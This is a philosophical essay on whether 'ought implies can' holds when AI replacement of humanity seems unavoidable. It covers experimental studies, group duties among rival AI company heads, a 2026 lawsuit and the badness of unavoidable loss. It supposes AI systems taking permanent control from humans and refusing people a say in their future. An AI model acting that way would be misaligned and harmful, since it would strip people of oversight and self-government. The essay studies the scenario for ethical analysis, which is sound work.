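For his doctoral dissertation, Kyle Thompson (2019) repeated part of Chituc and colleagues' work, but he had participants think aloud as they answered, then interviewed them. His supervisor, Eric Schwitzgebel, describes the results in *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods in Experimental Philosophy* (2022).

In the main story, Brown has agreed to meet a friend at the cinema at six, but decides he doesn't want to see the film and deliberately waits until it is too late to get there on time. As in the original study, participants tended to agree that he ought to make it by six. But almost 90% gave explanations consistent with "ought implies can". Some meant that Brown should have left by 5:45, when he still could have made it, and others meant that he ought to try.

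In an exchange with Turri below Schwitzgebel's post, Thompson said he had considered whether his interview questions prompted people to change their answers. He thought people had clarified their views instead, because they often struggled with the "ought" question and answered more easily when he asked about a particular time. Turri objected that Thompson had overlooked the possibility that people first describe Brown's obligation and then, when questioned further, start thinking about what it would make sense to urge Brown to do. Thompson was open to this explanation but maintained that people don't violate the principle.

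Turri also pointed to an experiment in which he and Buckwalter compared moral and legal obligations. When Michael was paralysed, 78% of participants said he was morally obligated to save the girl but unable to, while 74% said he was unable and not legally obligated. Turri asked why people would misunderstand the question about morality but not the one about law. However, 61% also said Michael had no legal obligation when he could easily save her. Most of them seem to have thought that the law doesn't require strangers to rescue each other, so their answers are weak evidence about whether inability cancels a legal duty.

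### Blame, ideals and disbelief

There are several possible explanations of why people in the experiments sometimes say that a person ought to do the impossible. One is that they are blaming him. This fits the difference between their answers about Adams at home and Adams in his broken-down car. Vranas would expect that difference, since he thinks people naturally say "you ought" to someone who is to blame for being unable to act. Chituc and colleagues take the influence of blame as evidence against the principle. But if people say "he ought to" partly to blame Adams, their answers are weaker evidence that they think he still has a duty.

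In a third experiment, Turri found that people took Julia's "ought" as blame when she spoke to Alex about a delivery that was due yesterday, but not when it was due today. This counts somewhat against the blame explanation, because the statement about Adams was in the present tense. But when the delivery was due today, Alex had not yet done anything wrong, whereas Adams had already decided to break his promise.

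Participants might instead be using the ideal "ought", one of the uses that Bradley distinguishes, to say that it would be best if the girl lived. This could explain why 95% said that Michael ought to save her when no human being could, but not why 85% said that he had a duty to save her when he had been paralysed since birth.

Finally, people may not believe that the person is really unable to act. Many participants doubted that depression or a sudden paralysis made action impossible. The same problem affects the largest of these studies, *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"* (Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, 2018), which asked 1,070 people about a train passenger who stays seated when someone with a broken leg gets on. The paper describes a sleeping passenger as unable to give up the seat, but the typical participant somewhat agreed that he could. Each participant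 also rated only "can" or only "ought", so the study can't show that anyone accepted "ought" while denying "can".

Philosophers disagree about what the experiments show. Semler and Henne (2019), in *Recent experimental work on "ought" implies "can"*, think the experiments provide evidence that "ought" doesn't conceptually entail "can". Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, supports explanations on which the principle is both intuitive and true. The evidence seems strongest for a middle position. When nobody is at fault and the question is clear, most people's judgments fit the principle, but their use of "ought" for people who made themselves unable to act is too unsettled to support the claim that "ought" entails "can" in the way "bachelor" entails "unmarried".

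### From what people say to what they owe

Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Chituc's co-authors, went further in The Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016). He said participants had judged that a person ought to do what he couldn't. Many people find this unfair, he said, but "I think that's the way morality is."

A survey can't establish that, though it can weaken the argument that "ought implies can" must be true because of what everyone means by "ought". Henne and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence may not affect other arguments for the principle, such as the argument from deliberation, and they reject those arguments on other grounds. Kurthy and colleagues' 126 participants don't prove that the principle is true either. If 126 out of 127 people said that animals have no rights, we would learn what they believed, but not whether they were right.

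People's judgements can also depend on things that seem morally irrelevant. Kissinger-Knox and colleagues found that participants were more likely to say "you ought to give up the seat" than "Alex ought to give up the seat" when the passenger was asleep. They conclude that such judgements are unreliable evidence for or against "ought implies can", and that the experiments show at most that the principle isn't intuitive.

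The samples are also limited. Buckwalter and Turri, Kurthy and colleagues, and Turri (2017) all recruited US residents online, and nearly all the participants were native English speakers. Their answers are evidence about how Americans use "ought", "duty" and "obligated", and other languages may divide these ideas differently.

### Hearing "we ought to prevent replacement, but we cannot"

None of these experiments tested judgments about AI, or about anything a whole society was unable to do. Buckwalter applied his results to nations in a press release that Medical Xpress published as *People attribute moral obligation and blame, regardless of ability* (2015). He said that, for most people, learning that a nation can't take in more refugees doesn't settle what it is morally obliged to do. But all his stories were about individuals, so this was an extrapolation. Applying the results to the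 replacement of humanity by AI is also an extrapolation.

A listener will probably not find "we ought to prevent replacement, but we cannot" contradictory, since most participants readily chose sentences of that form. The listener might take the speaker to mean that people had a duty until it was too late, that someone is to blame, or that it would be much better if AI didn't replace us. If the speaker instead said "we cannot prevent replacement, but we ought to", the listener might be more inclined to take this to mean that the duty remains.

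If we asked her whether people are still obliged to prevent replacement now that they can't, she would probably say no. She might hesitate if we asked about a company that had deliberately made its AI impossible to stop, because the company would be like Adams waiting at home.

Her answer about duty would not show whether she thought replacement was bad. Kurthy and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate how serious the stories used in the study were. They rated the girl's drowning as the most serious, above the swimmer's death, the broken glass and the missed airport pickup. Yet 73% of those who answered the question about duty said that Michael, who could do nothing to save the girl, had no obligation to save her.

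## Unavoidable for whom, and from when

Suppose that only five companies can build superintelligence, and any one of them could do it alone. AI will replace humanity unless all five stop. Ines runs one of the five. She can shut down her own project but has no power over the other four, and as far as she can tell, none of them intends to stop.

Ines cannot prevent replacement by herself, because humanity keeps its place only if all five companies stop. Each of the other four can stop or continue, which gives 16 combinations, and her choice changes the outcome only in the one where all four stop. If "ought" implies "can", she has no duty to prevent replacement alone, and neither do the heads of the other companies.

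But all five heads are able to stop, and if they all did, replacement would not happen. So it is not unavoidable in the strict sense.

The chance that Ines's decision determines the outcome depends on how likely the other heads are to stop. If each of the four others will stop with probability p, independently of the rest, that chance is p⁴. This is about 66% if p is 0.9, about 6% if p is 0.5, and one in ten thousand if p is 0.1, though Ines and her company are the same in all three cases. The other heads can make the same calculation about her, so each head is part of the obstacle that the others cite.

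Ines also can't use "ought implies can" to justify continuing, because she can shut down her own project even though she can't prevent replacement. She may be right that shutting it down would be pointless while the others carry on, but that doesn't make her unable to do it. Nor will it persuade someone who thinks it is wrong to take part in building the successors at all.

### Whether the five have a duty together

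Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have a duty if it has no way of making decisions. Holly Lawford-Smith thinks it can't. According to Bill Wringe's *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, she argues that having a duty requires being able to try, with a reasonable chance of success, and that only agents can try. A company can try because it has a board that makes decisions, but five rival companies have no common board.

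The philosopher Stephanie Collins (2019) also holds that only organised groups have duties. These "collectives", such as states, limited companies and non-profits, can make decisions on moral grounds. "Coalitions", such as environmentalists, share goals but have no procedure for making decisions, and "combinations" don't even share goals. Collins thinks that instead of saying a coalition or combination has a duty, we should speak of its members' duties.

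The implications for Ines depend on how the five are related. Her company is a collective, so if it has a duty, she must use her position to help it comply. If the five are merely competitors, she should do the best she can given what she expects the others to do, which might mean staying in the race and making her own system as safe as possible. If all five want humanity to remain in charge, they are a coalition, and she should act on the presumption that the others will do their part, which seems to mean she should stop.

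Ines may also have a duty to organise the group. A review of Collins's book *Group Duties* quotes her principle that, when no other group is better placed to act, members of unorganised groups have "a duty to be responsive to the others" in order to produce the outcome or form a collective. Without anyone else's consent, Ines could telephone the other four, announce that she will stop if they do, and support a body with authority over all of them.

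Wringe thinks that an unorganised group can have a duty of its own. He imagines a boat sinking close to land. It will stay afloat only if the passengers who can swim jump out, and no single swimmer can save it by jumping. If there is no time to set up a way of making decisions, the swimmers never become a group agent. Yet if they all stay aboard and the others drown, the swimmers can hardly say that they had no duty to save the others because they couldn't have done so. Wringe concludes that people can do something together even if they are not a group agent and none of them can do it alone.

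On this view, the five heads may have a duty to prevent replacement, which may give Ines a duty to do her part. But her position is harder than a swimmer's, because if she acts alone she may lose her company and leave the work to someone more reckless, while a swimmer who jumps alone gets wet and reaches the shore.

Wringe also discusses a more dangerous case that Lawford-Smith had used. She says German soldiers in 1940 could not have launched a coup against Hitler because they had good reason to distrust one another. Wringe replies that if each of them had tried in the right way, they would have stopped him. He suspects that they collectively had a duty to do so, partly because we might expect them to feel guilt or shame afterwards. But he allows that fear, the risk of betrayal and ignorance of any effective plan might explain why they had no such duty. Similar factors could excuse the five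 heads without making it impossible for them to stop.

Part of this dispute may be about the word "agent". Vranas considers pedestrians who happen to see a mugging. He is willing to call them an agent if they can act together to stop it, and he denies that they have a duty to stop it if they can't. By that standard, the five heads could count as an agent without ever having met.

### What people believe they can do together

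Felix Pinkert proposed a more exact account of joint ability in 2014. As Wringe summarizes it, people are immediately able to do something together if exactly one way of doing it stands out and each of them believes she needs to play her part in it. They are indirectly able to do it if they can now take a step that would make them immediately able later, and the relevant people believe that it would.

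In the simple example, the five heads seem to have the immediate ability. The only way to prevent replacement is for all of them to stop, and each knows that her own stopping is necessary, even if she doubts that the others will join her. So Ines could not use "ought implies can" to show that the five have no joint duty. If there were several rival plans, such as a treaty, a limit on computer chips and a permanent shutdown, perhaps none would stand out. The heads would then first have to do something they believed would lead to a common plan, such as holding a meeting, and Ines's part would be to attend.

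Wringe rejects the requirement about belief. He describes rescuers who save a whole drowning crew one person at a time. At the start, none of the rescuers believes they can save everyone, and perhaps they only hope each step will help. If they succeed, and would also have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, it seems they were able to save everyone all along.

He also objects that the requirement would let people reduce their duties by spreading pessimism. If Ines convinced the other heads that nothing could stop superintelligence, they might no longer see a way to stop it, and by Pinkert's standard they would then be unable to. Her claim would remove their duty even if it was false. Wringe's complaint is that a serious duty should not be so easy to evade, not that Ines would escape blame.

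Ease cannot be the whole problem, because locking someone in a room is also easy, and a prisoner has no duty to attend a meeting across town. But the prisoner would still be locked in if he came to believe that the door was open. If the five heads became more hopeful, they could stop. This makes their gloom look less like an inability than like a mistake, though it may be a mistake that excuses them. (Wringe reports that Pinkert himself thinks people do have the necessary beliefs about many of the duties that might fall on humanity.)

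In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Anne Schwenkenbecher suggests starting with what a group's members know rather than what kind of group it is. According to Wringe, Schwenkenbecher accepts that some unorganised groups can have duties but denies that humanity as a whole can, because its members can't coordinate in the right way. On her approach, whether Ines and the other heads share a duty would depend largely on whether they know about one another's projects and how to reach one another. Five people who can contact one another are much more likely to share a duty than eight billion strangers.

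Even if the five share a duty, each may have a weightier duty that conflicts with it. In an example from Vranas, a corrupt official has one dose of an antidote, and two parents each have a poisoned daughter who needs it. Paying the official a bribe raises the chance of a parent's own daughter from 0 to 50% if the other parent also pays, and from 50% to 100% if the other doesn't. Vranas thinks each parent should therefore pay, although morality requires that neither does. The heads could be in the same position if each rightly thought that staying in the race would protect the people in her care. Each could then do what she individually ought to do, and together they could bring about what morality forbids.

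### Unable or unwilling

People who call replacement inevitable often say that humanity will never agree to stop it. David Estlund argues in *Utopophobia* (2020) that a standard of justice can be correct even if people will never live up to it. He distinguishes being unable to do something from being unable to bring oneself to do it. Southwood's *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?* quotes Estlund's example of Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to take it to the dump, though he wishes he had more willpower. If Bill tried to take it there and didn't give up, he would succeed, so on Estlund's account he is able to do it.

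Southwood reserves the word "feasible" for what people can bring themselves to do. Besides having the ability to do it, they must be capable of deciding to do it because they think they should, of trying, and of not giving up. Suppose a philosopher sits down every morning to review a paper but always ends up doing the crossword. Writing the review may be within his ability but not feasible for him.

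Southwood applies this to an imaginary country, Pecunia, where the middle classes can't bring themselves to work as hard once taxes for the poor have reduced their pay. He is torn over whether the Pecunians ought to help the poor through such taxes, because it seems unworldly to say that they ought to and too lenient to say that they needn't. He resolves this by distinguishing several uses of "ought". The deliberative "ought" implies "feasible", because there is no point in settling on a plan that one can't bring oneself to carry out. But the "ought" we use to say that people are acting wrongly does not. The Pecunians therefore act wrongly even though, in the deliberative sense, it is false that they ought to do otherwise.

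"Humanity will never agree" might express any of three claims:

- People could agree, but they won't.
- People can't bring themselves to agree.
- People would fail to stop AI even if they all tried.

Only the last claim describes an inability in Estlund's sense. The others describe something more like Bill's selfishness, shared by several billion people. Sutton's premise that no government or organisation speaks for humanity doesn't establish the last claim. It is a good reason to deny that humanity is a group agent and therefore, on Collins's view, that humanity has duties. But the swimmers on Wringe's boat could have saved it even though they had no government.

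Estlund also proposes a test for groups, which is that a group is able to meet a standard only if each member is able to do their part. People are able to sign treaties, admit inspectors and switch off computers, so humanity seems to pass. But Estlund offers the test only as a necessary condition, so passing it doesn't prove that humanity is able to stop AI. People might each be able to do their part and still fail because they couldn't find out what their parts were.

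One might object that this notion of what people can do together is too generous. It seems to imply that humanity can end all crime tomorrow, since every criminal is able to stop. In one sense that is true, and it is why we blame criminals. But a police chief would be wrong to plan next year's budget on the assumption that crime will end. Southwood explains why in *"The Thing To Do" Implies "Can"*. When we deliberate about what to do, we normally can't decide what other people do. I can ask whether you ought to buy a kayak, or whether you will, but I can't settle the question by deciding that you are to buy one.

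Whether other people's unwillingness is an excuse depends on who offers it. A farmer who would gladly accept any treaty can truthfully say that she can't stop AI because the great powers won't agree to one. For her, their refusal is as real an obstacle as a locked door. A president who refuses to sign can't say the same, because his refusal is part of the obstacle.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

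People who can't bring themselves to do something may still do it when someone else tells them to. Southwood supposes that Bill can't make himself stop dumping rubbish but would stop if the right person told him to. He concludes that "Bill ought to stop" can be true as advice or a demand, even though stopping is not feasible for Bill in Southwood's sense. Similarly, a company head who could never bring herself to abandon the race might do so if a judge ordered her to.

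On 12 November 2026, four American non-profit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups accuse the companies of violating California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also warn of a permanent loss of human control. In their complaint, they object that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

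The suit addresses the difficulty Ines faces. She has little reason to stop alone, but one court order could bind all five defendants at once, so none would have to trust the others to stop voluntarily. The comparison is imperfect because in her example no other company can build superintelligence. A Californian court cannot bind developers in China, for instance, so others might be able to continue even if the suit succeeded completely.

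The opening of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also gives a reason to act quickly. The plaintiffs say that the companies expect AI to begin improving itself without human help, and that it would then become impossible to control. They write that "Defendants must be stopped," which suggests they think there is still time to do so.

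The suit shows that some people act on the belief that they can stop frontier AI development, but it doesn't show that they can. The plaintiffs may not even be confident of success. Like Wringe's rescuers, they may be acting in hope, which can be sensible. If the judge refuses the order, that will close one route to prevention, but there may be others.

### When it becomes too late

A duty to prevent replacement may lapse when the ability does, but a group's ability need not disappear all at once. Suppose that things go as follows for the five companies, leaving governments aside:

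| Year | What happens | Who would have to refrain to prevent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Only the five companies know how to build superintelligence | The five heads |
| 2029 | One company publishes its design | The five heads and everyone else who can use the design |
| 2031 | A system built from the design takes permanent control | Refraining no longer helps |

The five heads can prevent replacement by themselves only until 2029. After that they also need the cooperation of perhaps thousands of strangers. Wringe could say that the larger group has a duty until 2031, because its members could still succeed if they all refrained. If Schwenkenbecher thought the strangers too numerous and scattered to coordinate, she could say that the shared duty lapsed in 2029. On Collins's view, the people involved would never have had a shared duty unless they had organised themselves. But their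 individual duties to organise would have been easiest to fulfil in 2027, when organising took only four telephone calls.

So "it is too late" can be true of one group and false of another. In 2030, the five heads might be unable to prevent replacement, while an international inspectorate with access to every large data centre still could. If no such inspectorate exists, that may be because nobody set one up in 2027, when people would have been able to, in Pinkert's indirect sense. Whoever neglected to do so may be to blame for the later inability, as the student who went to the movies was for his missing paper.

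### What people may still have to do

A person who can't prevent something may still be able to do something about it. In another of Southwood's examples, cyclones have grounded every flight out of Australia, so he can't keep his promise to attend a friend's wedding in New Zealand, but he can still telephone. If nobody can prevent replacement, people can still have duties to delay it, shape it, protect those it affects and prepare for it. Anyone who denies one of these duties has to show separately that fulfilling it is impossible or that there is no good reason to do so.

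One person may be able to delay replacement even if she cannot prevent it. If Ines's company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, her stopping might postpone replacement by half a year. For eight billion people, that would be four billion person-years of life under human control. Whether she has a duty to stop for this reason depends on the other effects of her stopping. If her rival is more careless than she is, stopping could also lead to worse successors.

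Shaping replacement means influencing which kind occurs. The people who build and regulate the successors probably have the most power to do this, and they have it mainly before control passes. They could test whether the systems care about people, refuse to release those that don't, and try to secure arrangements under which people keep their homes and run their own towns. An ordinary citizen can still vote for someone who promises these things, though she may be able to do no more than that.

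Protecting people often requires much less coordination. A mayor can look after residents who lose their livelihoods during the transition, and a doctor can treat patients who are ill with fear at the prospect. Even if helping a particular person is nobody's job, people may still have a reason to do it. Vranas describes a courthouse that must be kept free of dogs because the judge is allergic. The only person responsible for enforcing the rule has died. Vranas thinks that passers-by who know about the rule have no duty to remove a stray dog, but they may have a reason to.

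People can prepare for a loss of control by teaching their children skills they will need when humans no longer make the important decisions, and by keeping honest records of how it happened. They can also prepare for the forecast to be wrong. For example, the five heads might keep the means of shutting down their systems in working order even if they believe it is too late to prevent the loss.

Less of this would be possible if humanity were about to die out, because there would be no later life to prepare for and nobody to read the records. But a government that knew this could still tell people the truth, and a nurse could still sit with her patients.

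## Whether something can be bad when no alternative was possible

Calling something bad often means that it is worse than something else. A cold July, for example, is bad because most Julys are warmer. If replacement was the only thing that could have happened, there may be nothing for it to be worse than, in which case calling it bad would make no more sense than objecting to a fact of arithmetic.

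In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield suggests that a way of living and dying harms you only if it is worse than some other way you might have lived and died. If your death completes the best life you could still have had, it arguably deprives you of nothing. Someone could similarly argue that replacement by AI does not harm humanity if it completes the best history that was open to us.

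Some things are bad regardless of what the alternatives were. A toothache is bad because of how it feels, and if the AI successors tortured people, the torture would be bad even if nothing else could have happened. It is harder to explain how an unavoidable replacement could be bad just because it takes something away, such as control or future years of life. Philosophers have studied this problem most closely in the case of death, which takes everything away and which nobody can avoid.

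### Inevitable agony and inevitable death

Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that if death is bad, it is bad because of what it deprives us of, since being dead doesn't feel like anything. He compares it to a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. The man has few desires left, which a custodian satisfies, and he doesn't mind his condition. Nagel still thinks the man has suffered a catastrophe, because of the contrast with the person he was and could have gone on being. People who permanently lost control to kindly AI systems would keep their adult minds, so their loss would be smaller, but their contentment wouldn't prove that they had lost nothing.

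The injured man could have stayed healthy, whereas nobody can live forever. Nagel argues that this difference doesn't matter. If we were all inevitably going to die after six months of physical agony, the inevitability would not make the prospect any less unpleasant, and he asks why a deprivation should be different. If people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and he suggests that it may be one now, just more widespread.

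But Nagel also raises what he considers the most serious difficulty for the view that death is always an evil. There must be some limit on "how possible a possibility must be" before missing out on it counts as a misfortune. Blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and he thinks it would not be one for a man if all humans were naturally blind. Perhaps we object only to evils beyond the inevitable ones. That would explain why people generally regard the death of Keats in his twenties as tragic, but not the death of Tolstoy at 82.

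Nagel replies that a mole can't appreciate sight, while living has made us familiar with the goods that death takes away. Seen from outside, human beings have a natural lifespan, but a person's own experience contains no such limit, and his future seems open-ended to him. Nagel concludes only that a bad end may be in store for us all if there is no limit to the amount of life it would be good to have.

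### Aladdin's lamp and the trip to Barcelona

Draper (1999), in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, thinks Nagel's comparison with agony is too hasty, because agony by its nature involves distress and a deprivation need not. So inevitable agony could merit distress even if inevitable deprivations never did.

Draper starts from a formula that the philosopher Fred Feldman used to measure how bad an event is for someone. We take the value of the life she leads if the event happens and subtract the value of the life she would lead if it didn't. Suppose Feldman's life is worth 500 if he dies in a plane crash on the way to Europe and 1,100 if he arrives safely and enjoys his retirement. The value of the crash for him is then

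500 − 1,100 = −600.

Feldman concludes that the crash would be a terrible misfortune. Draper objects that, by the same formula, he suffers a far greater misfortune every day he fails to find Aladdin's lamp, since a genie's three wishes would improve his life enormously. Yet it would be silly to be upset about the lamp. Draper therefore distinguishes what is "comparatively bad" from a "genuine evil", which merits some negative emotion, such as sadness or dread.

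This means we can't answer the challenge just by imagining a future in which human beings govern themselves in perfect happiness forever and observing that replacement would be worse. Every actual day is worse than some impossible one, so the comparison doesn't show that replacement would be bad.

Draper supposes that jury duty stops him from taking a long-awaited trip to Barcelona with his dearest friends. He loses much less by missing the trip than by not finding the lamp, yet it is reasonable for him to be disappointed about the trip and not about the lamp. His hope for the trip doesn't explain the difference, because if he had spent his life hoping to find the lamp, his misfortune would be the wasted life. The fact that something prevented the trip doesn't explain it either. If someone offered a million dollars to the first person to climb Everest barefoot, the cold would prevent everyone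 from winning, but losing would be no misfortune.

According to Draper, the trip was within his reach and he was likely to take it. He proposes that an event is a misfortune for someone, and merits severe disappointment, if she was highly likely to receive a large benefit, knew this and hoped for it, and the event prevented it and left her with a much worse life. (He adds "other things being equal", to cover cases like that of a man who hopes to inherit from a sick aunt and is disappointed when she recovers.)

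Draper uses "likely" to refer to the actual chance, not what people believe. So if AI was always certain to replace humanity, people were never likely to keep control, however confident they felt, and Draper's principle gives them no grounds for disappointment. If replacement became unavoidable only in 2031, the principle might still apply to people who had a good chance of keeping control in 2030.

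But the principle states only one way for a deprivation to be an evil. Draper imagines a plague-ridden world in which most people die young. A girl there is unlikely to reach old age, so the principle doesn't apply to her. He thinks she could still reasonably be dissatisfied with the prospect of dying young, because it is reasonable for a human being to want a good human life. Similarly, people who never had much chance of keeping control over their future might be right to want that control, if a good human life requires it.

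### Losing what one already has

Draper could not find any deprivation that is both unavoidable for humans and unquestionably an evil. He found countless unavoidable ones that clearly are not evils, such as being unable to leap tall buildings. He therefore takes seriously the view that it is excessive to want more than a human being can have.

Other examples make him hesitate. If everyone inevitably lost the ability to enjoy anything during the last six months of life, he is "somewhat inclined" to say that we could reasonably be troubled by the prospect. He feels the same about the decline in mental sharpness that many people think old age must bring.

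One possible explanation is that people do perfectly well without magic lamps, but nobody can fare well without any enjoyment. Draper sees a problem with this. Someone in suspended animation for a million years enjoys nothing in that time, but she has no cause for complaint if she then wakes and lives out her full life.

Draper prefers an explanation based on loss, which he defines as being permanently deprived of a benefit one has already received. As a Californian, he might not mind never returning to New York, even if he would enjoy it. But he thinks Woody Allen, who is attached to the city, would be deeply depressed to leave it for good. Draper would also dread losing a dear friend forever, even if a spell would make him forget her and someone else would immediately take her place in his affections. He argues that sadness at losing what we are attached to is fitting even when the loss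 is unavoidable.

A follower of the ancient philosopher Epicurus would answer that it is foolish to get attached to things that can't last. Draper replies that attachments give most lives much of their meaning, so living without them might well be worse than feeling the sadness they bring. He admits that this is little more than a suggestion.

If he is right, replacement resembles losing a friend more than failing to find a lamp, because people already have some control over their future, though they share it very unequally, and many are attached to it. But the argument is weaker for people who don't care who is in charge, and it doesn't cover a girl born in 2060, twenty years after the successors take over. She can't lose a share in human control that she never had, which leaves open whether she is like the mole.

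Draper mentions a woman in a society with deeply rooted sexist norms who is inevitably denied the chance to develop her talents. Even if she never had that chance, she suffers a misfortune and can fittingly resent it, because she ought to have had it. Whether the girl born in 2060 is in the same position depends on whether people have a claim to govern themselves. The successors might also be able to give her a say in her future but refuse, in which case she would lack one because of their refusal and not because of a natural limit.

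### Two laboratories and the years they cost

Feldman's formula is a version of the counterfactual comparative account of harm. As Hanna's *Harm* (2015) states the account, an event is harmful overall for someone if and only if she would be better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. The "closest possible world" is the imagined course of events that differs least from the actual one. Such accounts are still dominant, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026).

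This definition doesn't require that anyone could have prevented the event, so on the comparative account an unavoidable replacement can harm people. How much it harms them depends on which event we imagine not happening.

Suppose that in 2040 lab A releases a system that kills everyone. Lab B has a similar system ready and would have released it in 2041, with the same result. No other lab could have built one. If neither lab had built one, humanity would have survived for another ten thousand years, and a woman who is 30 in 2040 would have lived to 80.

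| What we imagine away | When humanity ends | What the woman lost by it | What humanity lost by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's release | 2041 | 1 year | 1 year |
| B's project | 2040 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Both | About 12,040 | 50 years | 10,000 years |

A's directors can truthfully say that their act deprived her of only one year, and B's directors can say that theirs deprived her of none. But she has lost 50 years, and if we assess each company separately, nobody seems to have caused the loss of the other 49.

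Many philosophers regard cases with a backup cause as a serious problem for the comparative account. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, reports that the problem has led some of them to suggest giving up the account, and perhaps even the notion of harm. A related problem arises when two causes operate at once. In an example from Petersson (2018), a journal rejects a paper if either of its two reviewers recommends this, and both recommend rejecting his. The journal would still have rejected the paper if one of them had liked it, so on the simple comparative account neither reviewer harmed him.

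Derek Parfit suggested that events can harm someone together even when none of them does so alone. On this view, A's release and B's project together deprive the woman of fifty years. Other philosophers have objected to the best-known ways of working out this idea. Thieme offers a different solution in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, arguing that the comparative account goes wrong by judging every act by the same criterion. He thinks a situation raises particular questions about what would be good for someone, and that only some alternatives are directly relevant to those questions. In the case of the labs, we might ask what the woman gains if A holds back while B goes ahead, which is one year, or what she gains if nobody builds such a system, which is fifty.

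Given B, A's release made little difference, because humanity would have been replaced anyway. But humanity still lost ten thousand years by being replaced, so it doesn't follow that replacement in 2040 isn't so bad. We can say this without settling how to divide the harm between the labs.

If there were a hundred labs, each ready to act a day after the one before, replacement would be much harder to avoid. A's release would deprive the woman of only a day, but she would still lose fifty years in total.

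### An end that has to come sometime

The figure of ten thousand years is based on the assumption that humanity would have ended at some point. Handfield points out that, on the best evidence from physics, humanity can't last forever, because the stars will go out and eventually there won't be enough energy for living things, so the alternative to extinction now is a later extinction.

In *On becoming extinct* (2002), James Lenman asks why it should be better for humanity to go extinct later rather than sooner. He grants that people have good reasons to care about the generations that follow them. Handfield explains that Lenman compares the prospect of imminent extinction to discovering that one can't have the children one had planned on. Much of what we work for needs successors to carry it on. But some generation has to suffer this disappointment, and Lenman thinks that, since extinction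 will happen sometime, "it makes no very obvious difference" from an impersonal standpoint when it happens.

Suppose that being the last generation costs people L, whenever it happens. Let V be the value of human history up to 2040, and G the value of everything that would happen in the ten thousand years after that. If humanity ends in 2040, the total is V − L. If it ends in 12,040, the total is V + G − L. The difference is

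(V + G − L) − (V − L) = G.

L cancels out, as Lenman argues. That leaves G, the value of the extra years, so the argument succeeds only if G is zero or there is some reason not to count it.

Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, thinks we should count the value that a longer human history would add. People with no personal stake in the future can still hope that humanity lasts, because a longer history may contain more of what is valuable. He presents this as a reply to both Lenman and Samuel Scheffler, who argues that much of what we do would matter less to us if nobody came after us. Cholbi's reason depends on what the extra lives are like, since an earlier end would be better if they were miserable.

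Someone could reject this reason by denying that it is good to create happy people. Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, describes the objection that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create new happy people. On that view, the fact that G consists of new happy lives does not count in favour of a later end. There may be other reasons to favour one. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses the idea that humanity has value in itself and that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to that value.

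Handfield offers a reply that doesn't rely on G. Delaying extinction by a century benefits the people who would otherwise have been the last generation, because others will carry on their projects. A later generation becomes the last one instead, but the delay doesn't make those people worse off, because they would not have existed without it. So in every possible history, the last generation has a reason to wish the end had come later, and no generation has a matching reason to wish it had come sooner. Handfield warns that these reasons leave out how much future people might suffer, and he thinks a time may come when it would be impartially better for humanity to end.

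Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, accepts Lenman's claim about the impersonal standpoint but doubts that later generations matter to us as much as Lenman supposes. Most people's goals, such as marriage or a career, don't need anyone to exist in a thousand years. But Trisel says we would be justified in feeling distressed if humanity were going to die out within a few months, because our own lives would be cut short. The people alive in 2040 in the example would have that reason for distress even if Lenman were entirely right.

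Lenman's argument is also harder to apply to a replacement in which people survive. Humanity has to die out sometime, but it could keep control of its future until then. So the point that extinction would only be happening sooner rather than later doesn't carry over to losing control.

### Logical, physical and practical impossibility

"No alternative was possible" can mean several things, and they don't affect regret in the same way.

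Something is practically impossible if nobody has the means to bring it about, even though no law of nature forbids it. A village without seismologists can't foresee an earthquake, and a woman in a sexist society can't become a surgeon if no hospital will train her. Regret clearly makes sense in such cases. Calling an outcome "unavoidable" in the strict sense implies only that avoiding it is practically impossible.

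Something is physically impossible if the laws of nature rule it out. Trisel observes that it doesn't bother us that we can't jump to the moon, because we understand that human beings have limits. He thinks we should likewise accept that we can't leave a permanent trace of ourselves. But if Draper is right about loss, it can still make sense to regret something that was physically impossible to avoid. A musician who is going deaf from a disease can regret it even if the laws of biology make a cure impossible, because she is losing something she had and loved. She has much more to regret than someone who has never been able to hear bats.

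Something is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself. A mathematician may wish that the square root of two were a fraction, but she can't say what she is missing. When something is impossible in this sense, there really is no alternative to compare the actual situation with, so there is nothing to regret.

Nagel discusses a similar impossibility. He thinks a man could not have been born much earlier than he was, because anyone born then would have been someone else. The centuries before his birth therefore didn't deprive him of anything. But we can easily describe him living longer, even if his death is inevitable. Nagel worries that this argument is too sophisticated to explain why people feel so differently about the time before birth and the time after death. In an example he credits to Robert Nozick, people grow from spores that existed for thousands of years before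 hatching. These people could have hatched earlier, and Nagel thinks they might regret the lost years, though not in the way many of us feel about death.

Neither logic nor any law of nature by itself rules out human control after 2040. We know what it would be like, because it would continue something that already exists. Humans can't keep control forever, since there will be no human beings after the stars go out. Someone who regrets that humanity won't govern itself forever may therefore be asking for too much, but she can regret that its self-government ended in 2040 without wanting it to last forever.

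## What would be lost if the successors were as good as us or better

The comparison between extinction in 2040 and extinction in 12,040 included the years that humanity would miss, but not the value of anything that came afterwards. If AI successors fill those ten thousand years with lives at least as good as ours, the world might be no worse overall. Someone could therefore accept that unavoidable outcomes are sometimes bad and still deny that this replacement is one of them.

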